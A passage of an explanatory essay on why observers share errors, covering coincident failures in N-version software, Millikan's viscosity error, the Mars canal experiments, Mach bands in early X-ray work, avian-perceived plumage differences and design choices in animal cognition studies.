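If the first observer fails on a case, there is an 85% chance that the case is hard, so the probability that the second observer also fails rises from 5.9% to 43%. The correlation between their errors is 0.39, which limits the effective number of observers to about 2.6, however many people take part.

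Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that the model is generous to N-version programming because it assumes that, for any given input, whether one program fails is independent of whether the other does. Nobody could guarantee that much separation in a real project. Even under this assumption, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent overall, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will come up. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applies the same reasoning to machines. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too.

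More accurate observers do not necessarily make independent errors, because the departure from independence depends on how much θ varies. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with a hypothetical population of programs, since nobody had yet measured θ for real ones. The programs fail on only 2 inputs in 10,000. If their failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty that they assumed, reaching that rate would take 17 versions. Knight and Leveson's results allow a rough check with real programs. Two of their programs picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, whereas independent failures would give about 0.5 in a million, the square of the average failure rate.

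### When a larger majority is wrong more often

A majority vote corrects errors only on cases that most observers get right. In the example above, a large group would almost never be wrong on the easy cases, but on the hard ones, where θ is one half, its majority would be no better than a coin toss. The group would still be wrong on 5% of all cases, compared with 5.9% for one person.

If θ is above one half, most observers are wrong, so a larger sample is more likely to have a wrong majority. In the table, the easy cases are unchanged and θ rises to 0.6 on the hard ones.

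| Voters | Majority wrong on hard cases | Majority wrong on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 65% | 6.5% |
| 11 | 75% | 7.5% |
| 101 | 98% | 9.8% |

Three voters do slightly better than one because they make almost no mistakes on the easy cases. Adding more voters then gains little on the easy cases, and the growing losses on the hard ones outweigh it. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where seven versions did better than any other number. In another, a large number of versions did worse than a single one. They considered the high values of θ in these examples unlikely in good software. But on a question that touches a common misconception, more than half of a group may well be wrong, and polling more of them then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

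### Observers who find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew all their programmers from one population, so the same cases were hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If an observer using method A fails on case *x* with probability θ_A(x), and one using method B with probability θ_B(x), then

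P(both fail) = (mean θ_A)(mean θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the two observers fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose we change the first example so that methods A and B each have a hard 10% of cases with θ = 0.5, and the two sets don't overlap. The observer using B fails on only 1% of A's hard cases, and the observer using A fails on only 1% of B's. The two observers now fail together on about 0.11% of cases, less than a third of the 0.35% that independence would give, although each is as error-prone as before. If half of A's hard cases were also hard for B, they would fail together on 1.3% of cases, well above the independent rate but still only about half of the 2.5% for two observers who use the same method.

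Real methods have seldom done as well as the theory allows. In their review, Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulties for two sets of programs. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, an example the review calls rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a very different method may be so much less accurate that pairing it with a good one gives worse results than using the good one twice. With three versions and a majority vote, mixing methods can do harm even when all of them are equally accurate. Anyone choosing methods because they fail differently therefore has to measure how accurate each one is and where it fails.

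### Physical constants

Physicists have measured the same constants repeatedly, so their records show how repeated measurement works outside a designed experiment. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined past measurements and recommended values and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. Judging the possible size of a systematic error takes some guesswork, and Henrion and Fischhoff likened the result to the overconfidence that psychologists find when people estimate their own uncertainty.

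The statistician W. J. Youden reported in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by a large multiple of the error that either had estimated from its own repeated observations. In a 1968 address, he reviewed 15 successive measurements of the astronomical unit, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, and found that none fell within the error range of the previous one.

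These were mostly individual errors, confined to one laboratory or technique, and researchers found them because another laboratory or a later technique gave a different answer.

Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge on the electron contained an error that other laboratories could have shared. Millikan timed tiny oil drops as they fell through air and as an electric field pulled them upwards. To convert the speeds into a charge, he needed the viscosity of air, which determines how strongly the air slows a falling drop, and the value he used was slightly too low. The charge depends on the viscosity raised to the power 3/2, so a 0.4% error in the viscosity becomes a 0.6% error in the charge, which is about the gap between Millikan's 1913 figure and the modern one. The discrepancy was not obvious at the time. The Caltech physicist Jesse DuMond recalled that in 1929 such constants were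 still uncertain by a fraction of a percent.

Another laboratory that repeated Millikan's oil-drop experiment with the same value for the viscosity of air would have got the same wrong charge, even if its staff had never heard of his result. Physicists discovered the error around 1930, when they calculated the charge from X-ray measurements of crystals, which do not involve air. New measurements of the viscosity then brought the oil-drop value into agreement with the X-ray value.

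Richard Feynman gave a different account of the same constant in a speech at Caltech in 1974. He said that the values published after Millikan's rose in small steps because physicists who got a figure well above his looked for a reason to distrust it, and looked less hard when their figure was close. That would be an error from following earlier results. Hiding Millikan's figure from the physicists would have prevented it, but would not have corrected the error in the viscosity.

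Millikan's own value was low because he used the wrong viscosity for air. Imitation could explain only why later physicists were slow to move away from his value, and Feynman gave no figures for how much it delayed them. If physicists had generally adjusted their results to match earlier ones, their values should have agreed more closely than their stated errors implied. Youden found that values from different laboratories usually differed by much more than their stated errors implied. This suggests that imitation was not the main influence on the values he compared, although they might have differed even more without it.

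## Errors that come from shared human perception

Human eyes merge details that are too fine to separate, exaggerate the edges of shadows and absorb ultraviolet light before it reaches the retina. Each of these limits can lead people who have never met to make the same error. Physicists who doubted Millikan's value for the viscosity of air could measure it again, but observers who doubt their own eyes still have to use them, and a colleague who checks the observation has the same kind of eyes.

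### The canals of Mars

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli drew a network of straight lines across Mars. Other astronomers saw lines too, and filled maps with them over the next 25 years. The American astronomer Percival Lowell argued that the lines were canals dug by intelligent beings. E. Walter Maunder, an astronomer at Greenwich, suggested in 1894 that they came from surface detail too small for the eye to separate.

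To test such explanations, Evans and Maunder (1903), in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the “Canals” observed on Mars*, showed drawings of the planet to boys at the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich. Most of the boys were between 12 and 14, and none knew what Mars looked like through a telescope. About twenty at a time sat at measured distances, usually between 17 and 38 feet, from a disc 3 to 6 inches across. Each boy had to fill in an empty circle with everything he was sure he could see. Nobody mentioned lines, and the experimenters watched to make sure the boys didn't copy.

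The first disc had large dark areas and six black dots, but no lines. Five of the six boys who sat about 35 feet away drew fine straight lines between some of the dots. None of the eight boys nearer the disc or the six farther back did so. For a later experiment, Evans and Maunder copied one of Lowell's drawings, keeping the dark spots he called oases but only three of his canals, all short and faint. All twenty boys drew canals that were not on the disc, and some drew lines between oases without drawing the oases.

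The fullest results came from a disc based on one of Schiaparelli's drawings. Evans and Maunder left out his canals and added small irregular marks, some winding like rivers. The table combines 55 drawings of this disc, 16 of them second attempts by boys who had moved closer.

| Distance in feet | Drawings | Canals drawn | Canals per drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 17 | 8 | 26 | 3.3 |
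| 19 | 5 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 23 | 9 | 36 | 4.0 |
| 25–26 | 3 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 28–29 | 8 | 21 | 2.6 |
| 33–34 | 9 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 37–38 | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |

Boys in the front seats could begin to make out the marks as they were, and most of those at the back saw nothing. Boys in between saw the marks fused into lines. This happened because the boys could usually notice a single black dot if it was at least 40 arcseconds across (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but could separate two neighbouring points only if the gap was about three times that width. So over a range of distances, they could tell that something was there but not what shape it was.

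The usual signs of good observation were misleading. The boys who copied the main features most faithfully also tended to draw the most canals, and the drawings agreed better about the canals than about the broad features that were actually on the disc. Three boys drew the same short line in a place where even Schiaparelli's maps had none. Eleven drew a shaded patch as a line, and only three drew it as a patch. Practice also increased the error, as seven boys who moved to the back row after drawing the disc from closer up saw more canals than other boys had seen from there. Memory explains some of this difference, but one of the seven added a canal he had not drawn before.

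Evans and Maunder concluded that astronomers had truthfully drawn what they saw, and that most of the canals were "the integration by the eye of minute details". They found less support for B. W. Lane's rival theory that the outlines of the planet's dark areas were enough to suggest canals. Nineteen boys who were shown a disc prepared to test this theory drew no canals.

These results show that people can see canals where there are none, but Mars might still have had real ones. To address this possibility, Evans and Maunder drew actual lines on a disc, and ten of eleven boys saw them easily, even from the back. People can see a straight line that is far narrower than the smallest dot they can see, so Evans and Maunder argued that real canals would have been obvious to every astronomer. This argument is weaker than the rest because the boys looked at a well-lit drawing across a room, whereas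 astronomers looked through an unsteady atmosphere, which could have hidden a real line from some of them. The canals the boys drew matched twelve on the published charts, perhaps partly because the disc kept Schiaparelli's outlines and had river-like marks running into two of his bays. Spacecraft settled the question. Mariner 4 photographed part of the planet in 1965, Mariner 9 mapped it in 1971 and 1972, and neither found a network of canals.

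### Where the astronomers disagreed

Astronomers never agreed about all the canals on Mars. Andrew Ellicott Douglass, who had worked at Lowell's observatory, had been drawing them since 1892. In *Illusions of Vision and the Canals of Mars* (1907), he reported that maps of the faintest canals, which could number in the hundreds, contradicted one another, and that even one person's drawings were inconsistent. He concluded that these canals were illusions and looked for their causes in the eye.

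One cause of the apparent canals on Mars was the rays that people see around a star, which come from irregularities in the lens of the eye. Douglass found that a black spot on a white background has similar faint dark rays. The lines he saw most easily on Mars ran in the same directions as two of the dark rays in his own eye. A ray 16 arcminutes long (an arcminute is 60 arcseconds) would cover 4 arcseconds of a planet magnified 240 times. When Mars is 16 arcseconds across, that is a quarter of its width, so the ray would look like a canal more than a thousand miles long. If two dark spots happened to lie along the ray, a canal would seem to connect them.

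The eye's lens differs from person to person, so errors caused by the rays it produces are mostly individual, and they lead to the kind of disagreement that made Douglass suspicious. One observer could still repeat the same error for years. Douglass noticed that astronomers tend to hold their heads in the same position, because the faint canals become disordered when the head moves. He advised them to tilt their heads by 20 or 30 degrees while observing, since a real line would stay in the same place on the planet.

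The other cause was a halo. Douglass saw a bright zone around a dark spot on a white background, and then a thin dark ring about 7 arcminutes from the spot's edge. A similar effect inside a broad stripe could make the stripe look double. He calculated that at a magnification of 400 this would happen to a stripe about 10 degrees wide on Mars, roughly the width of the double canals that Schiaparelli had drawn in 1881 and 1882. Changing the magnification would test this, because the two halves of an illusory double canal would stay the same distance apart in the eye, so the distance between them on Mars would seem to change, unlike that of a real one.

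If the halo has the same radius in everybody's eyes, as Douglass supposed but had not established, astronomers who used similar magnifications would have agreed about the false double canals, so comparing their drawings would not have revealed the error. Douglass relied on agreement to judge the rest of the map. Although he had found the errors that differed between drawings, he declared the larger canals real because observers had little trouble agreeing about them, and so he kept the errors that the drawings shared.

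### Mach bands and the first signs of X-ray diffraction

Douglass's halo also put a false dark line along the edge of any dark area. Physicists had known of stripes like this since 1865, when Ernst Mach described what are now called Mach bands. Bach's *Mach Bands* gives a simple demonstration in which brightness rises along an even slope from a dark area to a light one. People see a bright band where the slope meets the light area and a weaker dark band where it meets the dark area, although a light meter would detect neither.

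Researchers still disagree about what causes Mach bands. *Mach bands explained by response normalization* attributes them to early stages of vision that adjust their sensitivity locally to make their responses more equal. It also discusses a rival explanation, that people have learned to expect such patterns of light on sharply curved surfaces. Either way, a second person looking at the same slope in brightness will probably see the same bands.

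This mattered to physicists who wanted to know what X-rays were after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895. Waves spread out when they pass through a narrow slit, and light waves form bright and dark fringes whose spacing can be used to calculate the wavelength. If X-rays had formed fringes behind a slit, that would have been evidence that they were waves.

A slit's shadow can appear to have fringes even if the rays travel in straight lines. The source of the rays has some width, and each part of it casts an image of the slit in a slightly different place. Where all these images overlap, the exposure on the photographic plate is even. On either side, progressively fewer images overlap, so the exposure slopes down to nothing. A graph of exposure across the plate is therefore a trapezoid, the pattern on which Mach first reported his bands. Someone who examines the plate by eye may see a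 stripe at each place where the graph has a corner, and a colleague will confirm it.

The German physicist Ludwig Fomm reported stripes of this sort in 1896 and took them for diffraction. The usual explanation is that they were Mach bands. The shape of a slit's shadow makes this plausible, but confirming that Fomm's plates contained no real stripes would require measuring the plates with an instrument. Haga and Wind, at Groningen in the Netherlands, examined Fomm's stripes and worked out how the width of the source slit would alter a diffraction pattern. According to *Licht en X-stralen*, a report of a lecture in The Hague, Wind had hoped to announce there that his laboratory had discovered what X-rays were, but the physicists had to start again.

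Röntgen was more careful than most. In March 1897 he wrote that he had several times seen something very like diffraction through narrow slits, and had each time tested it by changing the conditions (communication reprinted in translation in IUCr's *50 Years of X-ray Diffraction*). *Optical properties of X-rays* (2012), a history of the subject, counts his attempts among the failures.

Haga and Wind then looked for a sign that X-rays are waves that did not depend on fringes. *On the deflexion of X-rays* describes their slit, which tapered from 14 thousandths of a millimetre to about 2. The image should narrow all the way along if X-rays travel in straight lines, but start to broaden again where the slit is narrowest if they are waves. After exposures of 100 to 200 hours, Haga and Wind reported this broadening and used it to estimate a wavelength of about 0.13 ångström (an ångström is a ten-millionth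 of a millimetre). The theorist Arnold Sommerfeld reanalysed their result in 1900 and got 1.35 ångström, about ten times as much.

Other physicists doubted that there was any broadening. Bernhard Walter and Robert Pohl repeated the experiment with better apparatus and reported in 1909 that they could detect no diffraction. At Sommerfeld's request, Peter Paul Koch then measured their photographs with a microphotometer, an instrument that records how much light passes through each point of a plate. In 1912, Sommerfeld used Koch's measurements of the broadening to calculate a wavelength of 0.4 ångström.

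Mach bands do not affect a microphotometer, so Koch's measurements avoided that error. But he was measuring Walter and Pohl's plates, so he could not correct a fault in the slit or the exposure. In 1907, Wilhelm Wien and Johannes Stark had separately provided support without using a slit, by calculating wavelengths of about 0.6 or 0.7 ångström from the energy of the electrons that produce the rays. The decisive evidence came later in 1912, when Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping, following an idea of Max Laue's, sent X-rays through a crystal, whose regularly spaced atoms diffract them into separate spots.

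The evidence in the Mach-band case is weaker than in the Mars experiments, which tested a class of boys, because nobody ran a similar test with Fomm's plates. But the case does show that trained observers can make such errors even with a photograph in front of them. A photograph is a permanent record that anyone can check, but people who check it by eye will all see the same false stripes.

### Birds whose sexes look alike

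Ornithologists have long sorted bird species by whether males and females differ in colour. Biologists use the size of the difference to study sexual selection, the evolution of traits that help an animal to win mates. For most of that time they judged the colours by eye, and they could agree because none of them could see ultraviolet light. *UV vision and its functions in birds* explains that the human eye absorbs light with wavelengths below 400 nanometres before it reaches the retina. Many birds can see down to about 300 nanometres. They typically have four types of colour-sensitive cell, called cones, while people have three, and each cone contains an oil droplet that narrows the range of colours it responds to.

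Spectrophotometry measures colour without relying on human vision. A researcher shines a lamp through an optical fibre onto a patch of feathers, and the instrument records how much light the feathers reflect at each wavelength from 300 to 700 nanometres. The measurements show whether male and female feathers differ, but not whether a bird could notice the difference.

For that, most researchers use a model by Misha Vorobyev and Daniel Osorio. At each wavelength, it multiplies the feather's reflectance by the available light and by the sensitivity of one type of cone, and then adds up the results to estimate how much light that cone catches. Let *f* be the logarithm of the catch, Δf the difference in *f* between the male patch and the female patch, and ω the noise in the cone's signal. For an eye with two types of cone, the distance between the two colours is

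ΔS = |Δf₁ − Δf₂| / √(ω₁² + ω₂²)

The formula for four types has more terms but works the same way. A distance of 1 is one just noticeable difference, or JND, the smallest difference a bird should be able to detect in ideal conditions. If both cones have a noise of 0.05, the balance between them must shift by about 7% to reach 1 JND.

The model showed differences between the sexes in many bird species whose males and females look alike to people. Hernández-Palma (2016), in *Light matters*, reports that Eaton (2005) found a difference of at least 1 JND in at least one patch of plumage in 92.8% of 139 such songbird species. Hernández-Palma found the same in 27 of 33 drab Amazonian species, mostly ovenbirds and woodcreepers. *Widespread Cryptic Dichromatism and Ultraviolet Reflectance* (2012) reports that the sexes look different to humans in about half the species of tanagers and their relatives,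 but that a model of bird vision showed differences in 97% of all the species.

These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Luro and Hauber (2022), in *Pressure for rapid and accurate mate recognition promotes avian‐perceived plumage sexual dichromatism*, note that 1 JND is a laboratory figure and that outdoor light varies with place and hour. They therefore counted differences above 1, 2 and 3 JND in 77 thrush species of the genus *Turdus*, which includes the blackbird. The table compares their figures with the others. The first two rows cover only species whose sexes people had judged alike, while the other two include species whose sexes look different to people. The thrush figures count differences in brightness as well as colour.

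| Birds | Species | Sexes differ at 1 JND | At 2 JND | At 3 JND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eaton's songbirds | 139 | 93% | 60% | – |
| Amazonian species | 33 | 82% | 27% | – |
| Tanagers and relatives | 376 | 97% | 76% | – |
| *Turdus* thrushes | 77 | 99% | 56% | 36% |

Counting a species when any one patch passes the threshold also raises the totals, because the more patches a researcher measures, the more likely one is to pass by chance. Luro and Hauber usually measured three males and three females of each species and averaged the distance over all nine male-female pairs. That average would be above zero even if the sexes were identical as groups, because any two birds differ a little.

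Older male saffron finches are golden yellow, but second-year males look like females to people. For *Lack of conspecific visual discrimination between second-year males and females* (2018), Benítez Saldívar and Massoni collected feathers from 177 wild finches. They used the same kind of model as the other researchers and did not test whether finches could tell one another apart. Depending on the patch, the average colour distance between a young male and a female was 0.85 to 1.74 JND, below their threshold of 2. The distance between two females was larger in every patch, ranging from 1.03 to 2.57 JND. They concluded that the birds could not distinguish the two groups by colour, so the human judgement seems to have been right in this case.

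The threshold alone would not have justified that conclusion. Benítez Saldívar and Massoni assumed a noise of 0.1, while Hernández-Palma assumed 0.05. Because ΔS is inversely proportional to the noise, using 0.05 would double all their distances. The distance between young males and females would then range from 1.7 to about 3.5 JND, and Hernández-Palma's rule would count the sexes as different. But the distances between females would also double, so comparing distances within and between the sexes would give the same result.

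Researchers rarely know the right model settings for the species they study. Bitton, Janisse and Doucet (2017), in *Assessing Sexual Dicromatism*, found complete measurements of the visual system for only eight bird species. They calculated scores for 70 species of pheasants and related birds under different assumptions. Changing the assumed cone proportions, or the wavelength to which the ultraviolet or violet cone was most sensitive, altered scores by 50% to 100%, and wrong values for several settings at once could produce errors of more than 650%. Biologists who use the model instead of judging by eye therefore share a new set of assumptions, so agreement between their studies is weaker evidence than it appears.

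Studies of bird coloration often share a source of error because many of them measure museum skins. Hung, Yeung and colleagues (2017), in *Himalayan black bulbuls (Hypsipetes leucocephalus niggerimus) exhibit sexual dichromatism under ultraviolet light*, measured 37 skins and 112 live black bulbuls, whose sex they knew from DNA. People see no difference between the sexes, but according to a model of bird vision, the males had redder beaks, brighter legs and darker plumage. The skins had faded, some of them within five years, and the body parts that differed between the sexes in skins were not the same as those that differed in live birds.

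### When the human error does little harm

Whether the human blind spot undermines a study depends on the research question. *Human Vision can Provide a Valid Proxy for Avian Perception* (Seddon, Tobias, Eaton and colleagues, 2010) compared human scores with scores from modelled bird vision in 71 species of antbirds. Some species that look alike to people probably look different to antbirds, but the two sets of scores were correlated. When Seddon and colleagues repeated earlier analyses with the bird-vision scores, the results were qualitatively the same.

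This does not contradict Eaton's earlier figure. People underestimate how many species have sexes that differ, but they can still roughly rank species by the size of the difference, and comparative studies depend mainly on that ranking. Similarly, Bitton and colleagues found that the model scores for their 70 species remained highly correlated whichever single setting they changed. Seddon and colleagues limited their conclusion to antbirds and suggested it might extend to other families whose eyes are sensitive to violet rather than ultraviolet.

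Ranking species by eye is of little use where people see no differences at all. Human observers would score all 33 of Hernández-Palma's species as zero, but the model found differences in 53% of the patches on birds from bright habitats, 20% on those from intermediate light and 38% on those from the dark forest floor. The human error was larger for some habitats than for others, so it would not have cancelled out in a comparison between them, and a biologist relying on human scores would have concluded that habitat made no difference. The forest-floor figure comes from only four species, but the comparison between bright and intermediate habitats is based on 29.

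### Do all people see the same illusions?

Any human observer might make the errors in the bird and X-ray examples, but researchers disagree about whether all people share certain illusions. The best-known case is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in pairs of short fins. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back like arrowheads.

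In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested people in a range of societies, many of them in Africa. Americans were among the most susceptible to the illusion, and some groups hardly experienced it. The researchers proposed that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read such angles as nearer or farther corners, and judge the lengths of the lines accordingly.

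Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged this explanation in 2025. They pointed to evidence that several other animals see the illusion, and that children who gained their sight through surgery saw it soon afterwards, before they had much chance to learn from buildings. They also argued that the early cross-cultural results were inconsistent. If they are right, the illusion comes from something basic in the way eyes and brains work, and people everywhere probably share it. The older studies are weak because the experimenter had to explain an unfamiliar task through an interpreter, and a misunderstanding can look like a difference in perception. The challenge is also incomplete, because an illusion can have an inborn cause and still vary in strength with experience.

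The Coffer illusion, a pattern of lines that people can see as either rectangles or circles, may divide people more clearly. In a 2025 study by Ivan Kroupin and colleagues, most British and American participants saw rectangles first, while most Himba participants from villages in rural Namibia saw circles first. Both answers are correct because the picture contains both shapes, but a panel drawn only from London might have agreed that it was a picture of rectangles.

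If an illusion varies between cultures, a more diverse group of observers can expose it, but only if someone compares the cultures' answers and asks why they differ. Suppose two lines are equal, but one looks 10% longer to 95 members of a panel of 100, while the other five see the lines as equal. The panel's average estimate of that line's length is still 9.5% too high, and the five may look like careless observers. If the illusion is universal, both groups will say the same line is longer, and someone will have to measure the lines with a ruler to find the error.

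## Errors that come from shared concepts and categories

A ruler can correct a misjudged length, but someone must first decide to measure length. Before they have any data, researchers also choose what to count, what to hold constant, which groups to compare and what result to call a success. If everyone in a field makes one of these choices the same way, they can all observe carefully and still share an error. People who write tests for AI systems face the same choices, but studies of animal minds provide some of the clearest examples, because the researchers and their subjects belong to different species.

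### Testing an elephant with a mirror

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mark test in 1970 to find out whether chimpanzees recognise themselves in a mirror. A researcher puts paint on a part of the animal's body that it can see only in the mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to touch the paint, the researcher concludes that it recognises itself.

In the mirror test, researchers count how often an animal touches a mark on its body. This suits chimpanzees, which have hands and pick at particular spots on their skin. Dolphins cannot touch their own heads, so researchers have instead looked for movements that turn the marked area towards the mirror. *Through the looking glass* (Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2022) notes that scientists disagree about which movements qualify. Elephants can reach most of their bodies with their trunks, but they groom themselves by throwing dust and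 bathing in mud. *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss, 2006) suggests that a small patch of paint may not matter to them. If so, counting touches cannot distinguish an elephant that doesn't recognise itself from one that does but has no interest in the paint.

Researchers must also decide what to hold constant. Giving every species the same mirror can be unfair, because a mirror that shows a whole person shows only part of an elephant. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had failed the test. Their mirror was fairly small and well out of reach of their trunks. Plotnik and colleagues thought that elephants might need to explore a mirror up close before they could understand it, so they fixed one 244 centimetres square to a wall in the elephant yard at the Bronx Zoo in New York.

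They tested three adult female elephants, Happy, Maxine and Patty. Each spent between 19% and 50% of her time near the mirror when it was uncovered, and at most 3% when it was covered. The researchers then painted a visible cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible one on the other, to control for the smell and feel of the paint. Happy visited the mirror twice, walked away and began touching the visible cross, then went back to the mirror and touched the cross again. While she was at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, she touched her head 12 times, always on or near the visible cross. Maxine and Patty touched neither cross.

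If elephants do need to explore a mirror with their trunks, a researcher who kept it out of reach would have recorded failures no matter how many elephants were tested. A larger sample would have made it look more certain that elephants cannot recognise themselves. But these two studies do not show that the mirror caused the earlier failure. Only one of the three elephants tested with the large mirror passed, and if a third of all elephants can pass, two picked at random will both fail 44% of the time. To find out whether the mirror made the difference, researchers would need to test similar elephants with both mirrors.

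The third decision is which groups to compare. Researchers usually sort species into those that recognise themselves and those that do not, although individuals within a species differ. Plotnik and colleagues point out that fewer than half of chimpanzees pass in some studies. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites a study in Kenya in which only two of 82 children passed or even turned their attention to the mark. It attributes this to culture or a lack of early experience with mirrors, not to a missing sense of self. Researchers apply a double standard if they look for such explanations when children fail but not when elephants do.

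Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as success. Happy touched the cross only on the first day she was marked. She ignored it on two later days, and none of the three elephants responded when the team repeated the test after two months. Plotnik and colleagues treated one pass as compelling evidence that the species has the ability. If they had required most of the animals to pass, or one animal to pass twice, the same observations would have counted as a failure.

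### Whose faces?

People find faces much harder to recognise upside down than upright, and the difference is greater for faces than for most other things. Psychologists call this the inversion effect and take it as a sign that people see a face as a whole instead of feature by feature. Two early studies, in squirrel monkeys and rhesus macaques, both found a larger effect for human faces than for ape or monkey faces, which might suggest that human faces are special even to monkeys.

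But *The Evolution of Holistic Processing of Faces* points out that the human pictures showed different people, while the ape and monkey pictures showed different species. The animals had to tell individual people apart, but they never had to tell individual macaques apart. Fur or muzzle shape may be enough to distinguish two species, even when the picture is upside down. The experimenters had treated each person as an individual and each monkey as an example of its species. A hundred laboratories using the same pictures could all have found a larger effect for human faces without being able to tell whether the species of the face or the difficulty of the task had caused it.

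Frans de Waal, who co-wrote the elephant study, has argued that apes once seemed poor at recognising faces because researchers tested them on human ones. In a broader test reported in 1998, Lisa Parr and colleagues had five chimpanzees match photographs of unfamiliar chimpanzees, humans, capuchin monkeys and cars. Turning the photographs upside down made the chimpanzees significantly worse at matching chimpanzee and human faces, but not capuchin faces or cars.

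The choice of face therefore did affect the result, though not quite as de Waal's account suggests. In this experiment, human faces produced the same result as chimpanzee faces, and a study using only capuchin faces would have missed the effect. Similarly, Tomonaga and Imura (2015), in *Efficient search for a face by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found that chimpanzees quickly picked out chimpanzee and human faces among other objects, but not monkey faces. Captive chimpanzees see people every day, so familiarity may matter as much as species. If it does, a researcher who used only human faces would underestimate chimpanzees that had met few people, and testing more chimpanzees with the same background would not correct the mistake.

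### Comparing apes with children

Many psychologists have concluded that young children understand other people's intentions, knowledge or attention in ways that apes do not. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) examines nine studies that compared children and apes directly, reached such conclusions and attributed the difference to evolution. In all nine, the children and apes also differed in test setting, relevant experience, recruitment and test procedure. In eight, their ages did not overlap. One study compared 12-month-old infants with apes whose average age was 19 years.

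Two studies of pointing show how much the procedure can matter. In the first, researchers placed toys less than 2 metres from one-year-olds but food 6 metres from apes, both out of reach. About half the children pointed from where they were, while all ten apes first moved as close to the food as they could. The researchers concluded that only humans assume a common understanding that lets them point from a distance. In the second, Leavens and his co-workers offered food to 166 chimpanzees at distances like those used for the children, and about half the chimpanzees also signalled without moving closer.

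If other laboratories had repeated the original experiment with the same distances, they would probably have found the same gap between children and apes, and each result would have seemed to confirm a difference between the species. The later study shows that the gap can disappear when the distances are similar, but it does not prove that distance caused the gap, because it was observational and differed from the original in other ways.

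Experience may matter even more. Children need about nine months of living with people who point before they can follow a pointing finger to something nearby, and almost twice as long to follow one to something behind them. Most of the apes in the nine studies grew up in institutions, without this experience. One study included two apes raised by people, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika. These two did about as well as the children, although the apes as a group did worse. Two animals are too few to settle the question, but averaging their results with the others' hid the possibility that upbringing explained the gap between apes and children.

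The researchers labelled their groups "human" and "ape". They could equally have labelled them "raised among people who point" and "raised in institutions", and the same scores would then have looked like evidence about upbringing. Because there were no institution-raised children and only a couple of home-raised apes, the researchers could not tell from the scores whether species or upbringing explained the difference.

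Leavens and colleagues show only that the conclusion does not follow from these studies; apes and children may still differ in ability. The largest of the nine studies, which gave a series of tasks to 105 two-year-olds and 138 apes, provides some evidence that they do. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* reports that the apes did as well as the children on tasks about the physical world and fell behind only on social ones. If cages or unfamiliar procedures had held the apes back generally, they should have done worse on both kinds of task.

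But this result does not rule out a lack of experience with human gestures, which would affect mainly the social tasks. *The lemur baseline* compared seven species, from mouse lemurs to chimpanzees, on the same series of tasks. The species differed on every scale except communication. They may be equally good at communicating, or tasks based on human communication may be so unfamiliar to all of them that the scores cannot reveal any differences.

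### Eddington's net

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), the astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a man who studies sea life by casting a net with a two-inch mesh. The man concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. Both statements are true of everything he has caught.

Casting the net again could refute the claim about gills, because any catch might include a creature without them, but it could never refute the claim about size, because creatures small enough to disprove it always slip through the mesh. The two claims seem equally well supported until someone examines the net.

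Eddington has a helpful onlooker suggest that the man could have reached his first conclusion by examining the net instead of the fish. Leavens and colleagues did roughly the same. They could tell from how the researchers had chosen and tested the groups that the experiments could not separate the effects of species from those of upbringing, so they did not need to test another ape.

The philosopher C. D. Broad's review *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1940) highlights Eddington's distinction between two kinds of subjectivity. Personal subjectivity comes from an individual observer's position and motion, while generic subjectivity comes from the senses and intellect that all humans share. Relativity deals with personal subjectivity by describing the world in a form that suits every possible observer, but it does not deal with generic subjectivity, because all of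 these observers are assumed to reason like humans. The two kinds correspond closely to individual and shared error, except that Eddington did not regard generic subjectivity as an error.

When someone objects that the sea contains creatures too small for his net, Eddington's fisherman replies that whatever his net cannot catch is not a fish. Eddington thought physicists could say something similar, because he defined physical knowledge by how people obtain it. This reply may or may not make sense for a limit that all humans share, but it does not defend the animal studies, because the researchers made claims about what elephants and apes can do, not just about how they performed with a particular mirror or at a particular distance.

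Eddington also took the idea much further than the fishing story can support. He believed that the fundamental laws of physics, and even the values of four constants, followed from the way people observe and think. He argued that one of these constants, which governs the strength of electromagnetism, was exactly 137, but later measurements put it at 137.036. Conclusions about how observers shape what they find can also be wrong, and have to be checked against observations.

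### Assumptions that a whole community shares

People who use different concepts might notice errors that a group's shared concepts hide. The philosopher Helen Longino developed this idea in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She argued that observations support a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, which link what scientists see to what they conclude. Two scientists with different assumptions can therefore treat the same observation as evidence for different hypotheses.

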